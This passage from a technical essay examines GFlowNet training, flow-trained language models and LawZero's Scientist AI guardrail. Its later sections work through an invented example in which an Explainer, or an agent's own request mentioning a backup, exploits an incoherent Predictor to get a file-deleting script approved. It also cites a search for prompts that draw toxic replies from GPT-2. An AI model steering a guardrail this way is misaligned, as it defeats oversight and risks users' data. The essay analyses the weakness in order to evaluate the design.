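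To remedy this, Malek and colleagues add a second GFlowNet, trained to find trajectories the first has not learned. Its reward is the ordinary reward plus a multiple of the first network's loss. The first network then trains on a mixture of trajectories from both networks. They compared this method, Loss-Guided GFlowNets, with ordinary training and with Sibling Augmented GFlowNets, an earlier method that rewards a second network for novelty. The table gives their grid results after 10,000 trajectories, converted to total variation distance.

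| Grid | Ordinary training | Sibling Augmented | Loss-Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 32 positions per side | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 dimensions, 128 positions per side | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 4 dimensions, 4 positions per side | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 dimensions, 8 positions per side | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 dimensions, 16 positions per side | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

High rewards lie near the grid's corners, and there are four corners in two dimensions and 16 in four. A sampler that found only one corner region would have an error of 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.94 in four. Ordinary training came close to these errors on every grid except the smallest, where it worked. Both remedies removed most of the error, and neither was clearly better.

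The loss-guided method had a much larger advantage on strings of balanced brackets. Malek and colleagues compared the probability each sampler gave to complete, valid strings with the probability it should have given them. For strings of 48 brackets, the difference was 0.99 with ordinary training and with the novelty reward, but 0.05 with the loss-guided method. The loss-guided method also sampled 7,553 different valid strings, compared with 54 for ordinary training. Ordinary training did well at length 24, where the difference was 0.01, but not at lengths 16 and 32, where it was 0.92.

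On causal graphs, the task closest to sampling theories, the benefit of the loss-guided method is hard to see. With 13 variables, its graphs differed from the true graph by 63.0 arrows on average, compared with 64.2 for ordinary training. The results varied by about three to five arrows between runs, and each method had only three runs. The arrow probabilities also separated real arrows from absent ones little better than chance, with scores of 0.56 and 0.57. Malek and colleagues report a clear advantage for graphs with nine or more variables, but most of the differences are within the variation between runs.

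In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) object that a second network whose reward includes the original one keeps returning to regions the first network has already learned. Malek and colleagues include that reward deliberately, to give the second network a stable target while the loss keeps changing. Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead exclude the well-learned regions with a new condition, *divergent trajectory balance*. For the second network, with total flow Z′ and forward policy P′, the loss on a trajectory τ that ends in x is

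[log( Z′ P′(τ) / (R(x)^β P_B(τ | x)) + I )]²

I is 1 if the first network gives x at least a fraction α of x's reward, and 0 otherwise. When I is 0, the loss is the ordinary trajectory balance loss on the reward raised to the power β. When I is 1, the loss is zero only if the second network never produces x.

For example, in the last row of the earlier table, the sampler chooses A 99.9% of the time. Its estimate of Z would be about 2, so it gives the fuse and the wiring about the right reward of 1 each, but gives the storm less than 0.002 instead of 5. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, the second network should avoid the fuse and the wiring and draw the storm and the cable in a ratio of 5 to 1. Its total flow Z′ would be 6. The method weights each network's trajectories in proportion to its total flow, so three quarters of the training weight would go to the neglected opening.

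Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that when both networks minimise their losses, the first network samples correctly. They also prove that if both have collapsed onto the same set of objects, the expected update pushes the second network out of that set. But the update doesn't direct it towards the good objects outside the set, so in a huge space the second network may still take a long time to find them.

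In their tests, this method came closest to the correct distribution on a small grid and on a random-walk task. They also searched among about 10¹³ short proteins for ones that another model rated at least 95% likely to kill microbes, and found roughly ten times as many as competing methods. The protein search, like the molecule task in the first GFlowNet experiments, measures only the number of discoveries, so it is weaker evidence about posterior sampling than the other two tests.

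Finding an object in training doesn't ensure that the sampler keeps producing it. Lei and colleagues tested several methods on RNA sequences, with 8,967 top-scoring targets among 268 million possibilities. A method called Adaptive Teachers, which steers a second network towards high losses, found 5,397 targets during training, but 100,000 draws from its finished sampler contained only 605. Lei and colleagues' own method limits loss spikes by adding the same extra flow to both sides of the balance condition. It found fewer targets in training (3,483), but its finished sampler produced more (704). They raised the reward to the power 20, so the test is weak evidence about sampling a posterior.

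Early pieces also remain a weak point in language models trained as GFlowNets. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes "prefix collapse" in these models and attributes it to weak feedback to early prefixes and the reuse of old trajectories that don't represent the correct flows.

### Reweighting the finished explanations

An operator can correct some early errors after sampling by using *importance weighting*. The reward of each finished explanation is known, and the operator can calculate or estimate the probability that the sampler produces it. The operator weights each explanation by its reward divided by this probability. The weighted average of the explanations' predictions then approaches the right answer as the number of draws grows.

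Reweighting works well for the sampler that chooses A 60% of the time. Explanations that place the fault in the street get four and a half times the weight of the others, and 100 draws are worth about 66 from a perfect sampler. For the sampler that chooses A 99.9% of the time, 1,000 draws are worth about two. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 draws places the fault in the street, and reweighting can't restore explanations that were never drawn. In that case, the reweighted answer about the neighbours would be 5%, and the draws would show no disagreement that could reveal the error.

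### When new data arrive

Errors can also carry over from one round of learning to the next. A system that keeps receiving data can use its current posterior as the prior for the next batch, without reprocessing the old data. Da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024) train GFlowNets this way in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, using the previous sampler as the prior.

The error after an update is provably at most the sum of four parts: the error in fitting the new sampler, the error in the new total flow, the previous sampler's error and the error in its total flow. All four are measured on a logarithmic scale, so giving a good explanation far too little probability produces a large error. Suppose the previous sampler chose A 99.9% of the time. Its odds of the storm against the fuse would be about 3,000 times too low. Even if the next update is perfect, the new data would have to favour the storm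 by an extra factor of 3,000 to compensate.

Da Silva and colleagues find that an early error matters little when a large batch of new data provides enough evidence to outweigh it. With small batches, the error can persist through many updates. They suggest restarting from an earlier, more accurate sampler when the latest one is poor, which means reprocessing the data that has arrived since then. Someone must first notice that the latest sampler is poor, which is difficult when its training loss is low.

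## What changes when the explanations are sentences scored by a language model?

When the explanations are sentences, a language model is the easiest scorer to obtain. A balance loss trains the sampler to match the language model's scores, including any errors in them, so the sampler can reach a loss of zero and still draw explanations in the wrong proportions.

The 2025 plan cites one working example of this approach, *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, by Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues, including Bengio.

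### Sampling the missing middle

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, so it can easily continue a text but can't easily fill a gap in one. In one of the paper's examples, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." A good middle would be "She ate a mouse." A model that writes from left to right chooses the middle without taking the ending into account.

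Hu, Jain and colleagues treat a chain of reasoning as the same kind of gap. X is the question, Y the answer and Z the hidden chain between them. The posterior over chains is

P(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to a whole text, and the sum runs over all possible chains Z′. The top is easy to calculate by multiplying the token probabilities. The bottom is the familiar intractable total, so they use the top as the reward, R(Z) = p(XZY). Since X is fixed, this amounts to p(Z | X) × p(Y | XZ). The first factor acts as the prior of the chain, and the second as the likelihood of the answer.

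The method uses two copies of the language model. One stays frozen and supplies the score. The other becomes the sampler, and training changes only a small set of added parameters. When the answer is unknown, the sampler receives only the question. It learns from solved examples, then draws several chains of reasoning for a new question. The frozen model gives an answer after each chain.

The loss is a form of sub-trajectory balance. A chain may stop after any token, so every prefix has its own score Rᵢ, the reward it would earn by stopping there. In a balanced network, the flow through a prefix times the probability of stopping there equals Rᵢ. The flow is therefore Rᵢ divided by the stopping probability, and the network doesn't have to learn it separately. For every pair of positions i < j, the loss adds

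[log( Rᵢ × P(zᵢ₊₁ … zⱼ | z₁ … zᵢ) × P(stop | j) / (Rⱼ × P(stop | i)) )]²

An early token gets feedback from every stretch of text that contains it, and not just from the finished chain.

### The experiments of 2023

In the clearest check, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. It strongly favoured some numbers, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. Flow training reduced this to less than 0.0001. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers but left the skew, because all valid numbers earn the same reward and maximising reward therefore does not even out their probabilities.

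Two other tasks concerned ordinary text. In one, GPT-2 XL wrote a likely next sentence for a prompt. The best of eight flow-trained samples scored higher than the best from beam search, which extends several leading partial sentences at once. Beam search needed about five times the computation to match that score, and its sentences were less varied. In the other, the sampler supplied the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 4.3 for the original stories. None of the available base models gave plausible stories a high score, so Hu, Jain and colleagues first trained the scorer on the whole story collection.

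The last two tasks, both with GPT-J, involved something closer to an explanation. In one, the model gave a short reason and then labelled a sentence from a film review as objective or subjective, and the final label was the majority choice across ten samples. In the other, it added and subtracted using a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. The arithmetic training problems had three or four numbers, so problems with five were new to the model.

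| Task | Flow training | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | – |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 81.1% | 69.1% | – |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

The arithmetic gains depended heavily on demonstrations. Training included 1,000 questions with answers and 50 demonstrations with the full chain of steps. Without the demonstrations, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%, presumably because the sampler rarely found a correct chain by itself, which is the same problem of missed modes.

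### When the score favours the wrong chain

This method corrects one fault of imitation because it raises or lowers the probability of an opening according to how well the chains that follow it lead to the known answer. The correction depends on the quality of the score, however, and Hu, Jain and colleagues report that their base models sometimes assigned a very high likelihood to incorrect chains. For the arithmetic task, they placed three worked examples before the question whenever they calculated a score, which helped somewhat.

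The paper's sample scores show how bad the problem can be. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-trained model just repeated the expression and never called the calculator. This useless string had a log score of −2.39. It scored about 11,000 times as high as the correct chain, which had three calculator steps and a log score of −11.72. One reason is that each extra token multiplies the score by another probability below one, which favours short chains.

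Hu, Jain and colleagues argue that the flow-trained sampler resists a faulty reward because it matches the whole distribution instead of collapsing onto a single peak. That can't be the full explanation, because a sampler that matched the reward exactly would write the useless string 11,000 times as often as the correct chain. The sampler wrote correct chains most of the time, so it probably didn't match the reward closely. The 50 demonstrations may have kept it near the good chains, and more training towards a loss of zero could have made it worse.

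The sampler also made less obvious errors. For 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, it wrote 7 + 3 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1, 1 + 4 = 5. Each step is correct, but the chain leaves out the final 9, so it ends at 5 instead of 14. Hu, Jain and colleagues suspect that the scorer rates chains with such errors as highly as correct ones.

Language models have an especially hard time giving a low score to an opening that contradicts the evidence. The score is a product of probabilities, one for each piece of text given everything before it. After "the fault is in the house", the continuation "a fuse blew" is natural and gets a high probability. The known answer doesn't help much either, because a blown fuse explains a dark kitchen just as well as a fallen line does. The penalty therefore has to come from the probability of the opening itself, which a language model estimates from what people tend to write.

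Take the power-cut example again, and suppose the scorer is right about everything except the fuse, which it overrates by a factor of nine.

| Explanation | Correct reward | Language model's score | Correct probability | Probability at zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House: a fuse blew | 1 | 9 | 12.5% | 56.25% |
| House: the wiring failed | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Street: a storm brought down a line | 5 | 5 | 62.5% | 31.25% |
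| Street: workers cut a cable | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 6.25% |

A perfectly trained sampler now starts in the house 62.5% of the time instead of 25%, and its estimate of the chance that the neighbours have lost power is 37.5% instead of 70%. The drift is in the target, so this sampler's balance loss is zero on every trajectory. The loss would penalise a sampler that drew from the true posterior. With Z at 8, that sampler's loss on the fuse would be (log 9)², or 4.8, and training would push it towards the wrong answer.

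The remedies for imperfect training don't work here. More draws only bring the average closer to 37.5%. Reweighting the finished explanations and comparing the sampler's probabilities with its rewards both rely on the same scores. Only information from outside the scorer, such as a record of what caused past power cuts, could reveal the error. Hu, Jain and colleagues write that the method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, so it leaves hallucination and miscalibration unchanged.

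### Nine wordings against one

Even a factually accurate scorer can produce wrong results because of wording. Suppose the storm and the fuse deserve equal weight, but the storm explanation has nine wordings, the fuse explanation has one, and all ten earn the same score. A sampler that draws texts in proportion to their scores then gives the storm 90% and the fuse 10%. The answer about the neighbours becomes 86%, when it should be 50%. The backward policy doesn't correct this, because each wording is a separate finished object.

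The severity of the problem depends on what the score measures. A judge that rates each text on its merits gives all nine wordings full marks, which produces the 90%. A language model's probabilities for texts must add up to one, so the wordings have to share probability. If people use the nine wordings equally often, each gets a ninth of their explanation's total, and the sampler gives each explanation 50%.

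Sharpening the reward, for example by squaring each score, upsets this balance. The storm explanation's nine wordings drop from 1/9 to 1/81 each, for a total of 1/9. The fuse explanation's single wording still scores 1, so the storm explanation's share falls from 50% to 10%. An explanation with many wordings can therefore gain or lose, depending on the score and the temperature. Hu, Jain and colleagues lowered the reward temperature to 0.5 by the end of the arithmetic training, which squares the scores.

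Paraphrases were common in their review task. For objective reviews, five of the sampler's seven most frequent reasons were variations on one idea, that the review deals with facts. The five had a combined share of 41%, but the most frequent of them had only 11%. Splitting the idea across wordings did little harm in a vote between two labels, because all five support the same label. It would matter more in a guardrail that averages over causes, and it makes a sampler look more varied than it is.

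### Probabilities for statements

The 2025 plan addresses this by assigning probabilities to statements instead of words. The probability of a chain is the probability that its first statement is true, times the probability that the second is true given the first, and so on. This differs from the probability of a text. If a storm has just torn the roof off a house, the statement "there was a storm" is almost certainly true, but the people inside are unlikely to say it because it is obvious.

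Truth probabilities would solve the paraphrase problem in principle. If the first wording of the storm explanation is true, the other eight are too. Each one multiplies the explanation's probability by 1, so it stays at 50% however many wordings the chain contains. In practice, the model has to recognise the paraphrases. If it gives each repeat a probability of 95% instead of 100%, eight repeats reduce the 50% to 33%.

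A sampler also needs options that exclude one another, and statements often can be true together. For example, "there was a storm" and "a line came down" can both be true, so their probabilities can add up to more than one, and the sampler can't use them directly as the probabilities of its next step. Instead, the sampler can take the statements one at a time and choose "true" or "false" for each. An explanation is then a list of statements, each marked true or false, and someone or something has to decide which statements to include.

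A simpler repair keeps the text probabilities but groups the wordings by meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) maps phrases to a fixed set of meanings, such as "urgent" and "routine", with a separate category for phrases that are ambiguous or irrelevant. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its phrases. The paper warns that the result may still depend on how the prompt words the evidence, whereas a true posterior depends only on the evidence.

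Adding up the wordings' scores is also right only if those scores are shares of one total. If each of the nine wordings has the full score, adding them up gives 90% again, and the system should instead count the score once per meaning. A sampler could do this by dividing each explanation's reward among its wordings, much as the backward policy divides flow among parents. This requires knowing how many wordings there are, or how likely each one is given the meaning, and nobody has a complete list of wordings for open-ended explanations.

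Whichever way a system does this, it relies on a model to interpret the sentences. In the 2026 redesign, Bengio and colleagues make this a formal assumption called adequate natural-language semantics. The assumption covers the meaning of statements that never appear in the data, including their ambiguity, and requires enough training data for the model to learn that meaning.

The probabilities must also agree with each other. Averaging over explanations should give the same answer as asking directly:

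P(Y | X) = Σ P(Z | X) × P(Y | X, Z)

*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models already satisfy this rule when they have to infer Z from evidence in the prompt. There is reason to doubt it, because earlier research cited in the paper found that language models break simpler rules. For example, the probabilities they give a statement and its negation may not add up to one.

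### Flow objectives at larger scale

Since 2025, researchers have applied flow objectives to much larger language models, mostly to make reinforcement learning for reasoning faster or more varied. The target is usually

R(y) = p_ref(y | x) × e^(βr)

where p_ref is the original model's probability of response y to question x, r is a reward such as 1 for a correct answer, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The original model takes the place of the prior. For mathematics and code, r comes from checking the final answer or running tests, which removes some of the scorer's errors. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning still earns the full reward.

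Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, split the work between machines that search for responses and one that trains on them. This is possible because trajectory balance can be used to train a model on responses that an older version of it produced. On school mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, the system trained nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only competitor with comparable accuracy. It was 1.5 times as fast as the fastest competitor, with 1.8% higher accuracy.

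The extra speed sometimes reduced variety. In a search for prompts that elicit toxic replies from GPT-2, the average distance between prompts was 0.65 with an ordinary single-machine GFlowNet and 0.42 with the faster system. With 64 searching processors, the faster system's average rose to 0.49. With Llama models, the faster system found slightly more varied prompts than the ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues draw about 20 responses per question to reduce noise in the trajectory balance updates, while comparable methods draw about four.

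In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. The larger model averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks when trained with FlowRL, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, both of which maximise reward. PPO did better on two of the six. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as varied as PPO's.

Responses of up to 8,000 tokens made the ordinary loss unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response, |y|. This changes the target. Setting their loss to zero gives

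P(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × (e^(βr) / Z)^|y|

so the reward now has an exponent that grows with the length. If all responses had 1,000 tokens, the reward would count a thousand times as strongly as in the original target. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, this may do no harm. For a posterior over explanations, it would be an extreme form of sharpening.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, brought the approach to models with up to 235 billion parameters. They found problems with the separate network that estimates Z. In a published FlowRL run, 55 of 421 updates were far too large. When they replaced the network's output with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.61% to 36.19%. Their method instead estimates Z from the group of responses already drawn for each question. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive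 programming site, within 25 points of OpenAI's o3-mini.

When a model trains on its own fresh samples, any term that doesn't depend on the response cancels out of the average update. This helps explain the result with random noise, since a bad Z makes training noisier without changing its average direction. But with a random Z, the loss no longer measures how well the sampler matches its target. Accuracy doesn't measure this either, because a model can answer correctly while sampling solutions in the wrong proportions. Liu and colleagues note that their proof describes the solution they aim for and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

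### Has anyone measured the early steps?

These three studies measured accuracy, speed and the variety of finished responses, but not how strongly the first steps determined the rest. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) does give early steps direct feedback during training. Its models reason in internal vectors instead of words, and they can stop after any step, give an answer and receive a reward. The loss also gives more weight to stretches of reasoning where the next step is more uncertain.

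The closest thing to a measurement is in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, by Xi Wang, Wenbo Lu and Shengjie Wang. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write molecules as strings, and recorded how varied the prefixes were at each length. With ordinary trajectory balance, the most common prefix at each length accounted for an average of 30% of the samples, and 86% of the valid molecules had five tokens or fewer. Their own method reduced these figures to 7% and 9%.

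For molecules, nobody knows how varied the prefixes ought to be. A second task is to write arithmetic expressions that equal 24. It has about 6,400 solutions, few enough to list, so a correct sampler should be able to produce all of them. The next table compares two losses under different ways of choosing which past examples the model trains on again.

| Loss | Past examples used in training | Correct expressions | Different solutions found |
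|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Those with high rewards | 100% | 5 |
| Trajectory balance | A deliberately varied selection | 99.6% | 642 |
| New loss | A deliberately varied selection | 99.4% | 1,337 |
| Trajectory balance | Drawn from the full list of solutions | 91.9% | 5,198 |
| New loss | Drawn from the full list of solutions | 94.5% | 5,221 |

The sampler in the first row is always right but covers almost none of the distribution. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank it first. The last two rows show that the language model can represent most of the solutions, so the narrow coverage comes mainly from the examples it trains on. Training repeatedly reinforces openings that many high-reward texts share, while the alternatives get little training. Once training covers nearly all the solutions, the choice of loss makes only a small difference.

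The new loss adds a second term that credits each prefix with the best scores found later in the same text. This gives early tokens a steadier signal, but the best score is not the total that a correct flow requires. Trajectory balance therefore remains the main term, and the paper shows that the extra term can move the solution only a limited distance from the correct one.

Their results also cast doubt on the loss that Hu, Jain and colleagues used in 2023. That loss includes the probability of stopping at every prefix, and a network can reduce many mismatches at once by making all these probabilities tiny. On the arithmetic expressions, the resulting texts were too long and only 23% were correct. On molecules, the loss still did worse than the new method in a 32-billion-parameter model. The 2023 experiments mostly used short chains, with limits of five tokens for the reviews and 20 for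 the arithmetic, which may have hidden the problem.

Wang, Lu and Wang measured how narrow the openings became, but did not directly measure their influence. That would require fixing different openings in a flow-trained language model, letting it finish each one many times, and comparing the results with a known posterior. The list of 6,400 solutions would be a good place to start because it gives the correct share of every opening.

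## Can a separate predictor that judges each statement prevent the steering?

A separate predictor prevents the drift that comes from choosing a statement too often, but it doesn't prevent all steering. If the predictor's probabilities contradict each other, choosing which statements to consider can change the answer, even if nobody asserts anything false.

### Raising a statement without asserting it

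In the 2026 redesign by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor judges each statement. It takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. It can answer immediately or first use the Explainer, which samples a small set of statements that may bear on the question. The Predictor then draws a truth value for each sampled statement from its own probabilities and estimates the probability of y given those values. The system can repeat this with several sets and average the results.

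When a GFlowNet adds "the fault is in the house" to an explanation, it asserts that the statement is true. In the power-cut example, a sampler that started with this statement in 60% of its runs instead of 25% lowered the estimate for the neighbours from 70% to 40%. An Explainer could include the same statement in every set without distorting the estimate this way, because the Predictor would mark it false three quarters of the time.

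The result still depends on the Predictor's judgement. If it gave the house a probability of 60%, the average would fall to 40% again. But the mistake would then be in a number that anyone can ask for and compare with the Predictor's other answers.

If the query mentions that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself as a statement for the Predictor to judge. For example, if the query includes a neighbour's report that a storm brought down the line, the Explainer must include "a storm brought down the line". During training, this gives the Predictor practice in judging whether claims are true as well as predicting who will make them.

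The Explainer may also propose a structure for its statements, such as a chain or a graph, which determines how the Predictor factors their joint probability. This gives the Explainer some influence even over a perfect Predictor. In the stolen-necklace example, a graph with no arrow between the thief and the method would wrongly treat them as independent. A full chain, in which each statement depends on all the earlier ones, avoids this error.

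### How does the Explainer learn?

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a "trained generative proposal model" and compare its output to chains of thought, but they don't specify how to train it or give a loss function. They mention GFlowNets only by citing the 2022 causal-graph sampler and the work by Hu, Jain and colleagues on language models. The redesign therefore leaves open whether the Explainer is trained with a flow objective.

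Related work doesn't rule out such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues want training to remove inconsistencies among the system's beliefs, an idea they take from *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) shows that GFlowNet training is a special case of this approach and derives a loss from it that improved convergence. The paper doesn't propose the loss for the Explainer, although Bengio is a co-author.

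LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says later posts will return to the Explainer, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the fullest informal account in *The Scientist AI*, where they call the two parts a generator and an estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator do no harm as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

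### Why the choice doesn't matter to a coherent Predictor

A Predictor is *coherent* if its answers obey the laws of probability. For any statement z, the law of total probability then gives

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

The left side doesn't contain z, so the right side must have the same value whichever statement the Explainer raises. The table shows this for the neighbours' power.

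| Statement raised | Probability that it is true | Neighbours without power if true | Neighbours without power if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is in the house | 25% | 5% | 91.7% | 70% |
| A storm brought down a line | 62.5% | 95% | 28.3% | 70% |
| Workers cut a cable | 12.5% | 75% | 69.3% | 70% |

The result also holds when the Explainer chooses later statements in the light of earlier truth values. Suppose it first raises the house, then asks about the fuse if the fault is there and about the storm if it isn't. Within each branch, the same law applies to the second statement, so averaging over its truth values returns the branch's estimate, 5% or 91.7%. Averaging the two branches then returns 70%. The same argument works for any number of steps:

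E[Q(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ₊₁)] = Q(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ)

Here the z's are statements with the truth values already drawn, and E is the average over the next truth value. The Explainer may use everything drawn so far to choose the next statement. The system must not throw away sets because of the answer they give, since that would change the average.

The law fixes the average over all possible draws, but a real system makes only a few, so it can miss an unlikely danger just as a GFlowNet can. Suppose a coherent Predictor puts the chance of harm from some action at 10%, and the Explainer raises a statement that has a 10% chance of being true. The estimated chance of harm is 91% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. With ten independent draws, there is a 35% chance that the statement comes out false every time and the system reports a 1% chance of harm. Without the Explainer, the Predictor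 would have reported 10%. Weighting the two estimates by their exact probabilities avoids this problem for one statement, but ten statements can have up to 1,024 combinations of true and false.

### Steering without a false statement

Bengio and colleagues expect that the Predictor's immediate answers may be incoherent. Suppose an AI agent requests permission to run a script that deletes old files, and a guardrail must block the script if the chance of permanent data loss is 5% or more. When asked directly, the Predictor estimates that chance at 10%. This estimate and the other numbers in the table are invented.

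| Statement raised | Probability that it is true | Harm if true | Harm if false | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10% | Block |
| There is a recent backup | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4% | Allow |
| The script can reach customer data | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | Block |

The Explainer can get the script approved by raising the possibility of a backup, without claiming that one exists. The Predictor may be right that the chance of a backup is 50%. But if the correct answer is 10%, at least one of its estimates of harm is too low, since no probability for the backup could bring their average above 6%. The estimates still look reasonable because a backup should reduce the risk. A coherent Predictor might have estimated 5% with a backup and 15% without.

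The guardrail in the redesign compares the *log-odds* of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), with and without the release or action, instead of using a fixed probability. It blocks when the increase reaches a threshold. If the chance of data loss is 2% when the script doesn't run, the increase is 1.7 by the direct estimate and 0.7 when estimated through the backup, so a threshold of 0.95 leads to the same two decisions. Raising the same statements for both estimates of the log-odds would help if the Predictor's error shifted both by a similar amount.

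Averaging over several sets also helps if the sets differ. If the other sets give 10%, the backup has to determine the answer in more than five sixths of the sets to bring the average below 5%. An Explainer that has learned to raise the backup almost every time would still get the script through.

A perfectly coherent Predictor would solve the problem, but it would also leave the Explainer nothing to improve at run time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which may justify much more confidence in a conjecture than the Predictor had at first. A coherent Predictor would already have taken into account how likely that sketch was to be valid. The Explainer can improve the expected answer only by exposing an incoherence, and wherever the Predictor is incoherent, the choice of statements affects the answer.

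People outside the system can also influence that choice. If the agent wrote "we have a recent backup" in its request, the Explainer would have to mention the backup. The redesign treats the sentence as a claim, so writing it doesn't by itself make the Predictor rate it as likely. But if the Predictor is incoherent, the agent only needs it to evaluate the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to manipulative queries, but leave a proper treatment of them to future work.

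Fornasiere and colleagues' neutrality requirement is therefore not enough. Even if a Predictor is neutral, meaning its errors are as likely to raise the harm estimate as to lower it, a process that searches for errors in one direction can turn them into a consistent bias. The Explainer might do this without having a goal, for example if its training happened to favour reassuring explanations.

### How coherent are today's models?

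*Latent Coherence* tested whether seven leading language models, none of which had any Scientist AI training, follow the law of total probability. In one problem, the models estimate the chance that a textile plant will close, given reports from several newspapers and their records of accuracy. The problem doesn't state whether one of the papers, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct chance of closure is 30.7%. The Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the chance of closure is 11.4% if it is and 37.4% if it isn't. Each model estimated these probabilities in separate calls, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

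GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to coherence. Their direct answers differed from their own averages by a mean of 0.08 and 0.12 log-odds, or less than two percentage points. Asking some of the questions in three different wordings separated random variation from lasting inconsistency. A system can remove the random variation by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers, but not the lasting inconsistency, which was 0.35 log-odds for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.27 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This inconsistency varied from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove it.

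The gap between 10% and 4% in the script example is 0.98 log-odds. Gaps of more than 0.5 occurred in 2 of 130 cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and in 32 of 130 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The largest average gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described in words, which resemble the questions a Scientist AI would face. When the problem stated every number and had a simple structure, almost all the gaps disappeared.

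For a rough idea of how much the choice of statement could matter, suppose the averages through different statements are normally distributed around 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 log-odds, the size of Gemini's lasting inconsistency. About one statement in 260 would then bring the estimate below 5%. An Explainer that chose statements without regard to the answer would seldom raise one of these, but a search through a thousand candidates would find about four. With GPT-6.1 Sol's figure of 0.08, there would be practically no such statements. This calculation assumes that different statements about one question scatter as much as different questions do, which the study didn't test. The study also left out questions with answers below 10%, where a guardrail would often have to work.

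Averaging over the unstated quantity didn't generally make the models more accurate. Depending on the model, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases. It did help in one case that resembles the kind of question a guardrail must answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to predict the success rate if technicians *imposed* slow charging on a batch of batteries. Its direct answer was 67.35%, the success rate of the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, many of which came from a better production line. Averaging its answers for each production line gave the correct 60.5%.

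Disagreement between the two answers is still a useful warning. For every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the error of those with a gap below 0.1. In the script example, a guardrail could compare 10% with 4% and refuse to decide, or it could use the higher figure. The redesign allows the system to abstain when its estimates are uncertain, but it uses the same symbol for the direct answer and the average, and leaves unclear which one to use when they differ. Always using the highest estimate could also block almost anything if the system searched through enough statements.

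### What does an incoherent argument cost?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will discourage arguments like the one about the backup. The Predictor must assign a probability to every statement in an argument, and the training objective J penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. They conclude that a multi-step argument can't be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free".

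This is correct. J is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query J covers, and the posterior is coherent. The clash between 10% and 4% must therefore raise J above zero, provided that J covers the queries involved. But the requirement specifies only where J is zero, not how quickly it rises, so the increase could be very small.

Samiei and colleagues provide one way to put a number on it. They measure how far a single joint distribution has to depart from each of the stated probabilities, add up the departures as Kullback–Leibler divergences weighted by confidence, and choose the distribution with the smallest total. If the Predictor gives a direct estimate p and its answers through another statement average to m, and all confidences are 1, this total works out as

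−2 log( √(pm) + √((1 − p)(1 − m)) )

The last column of the table compares it with a squared log ratio like the one in a balance loss.

| Direct estimate | Average through a statement | Gap in log-odds | Divergence penalty | Squared log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.98 | 0.0145 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.92 | 0.0014 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.92 | 0.00014 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 72% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |

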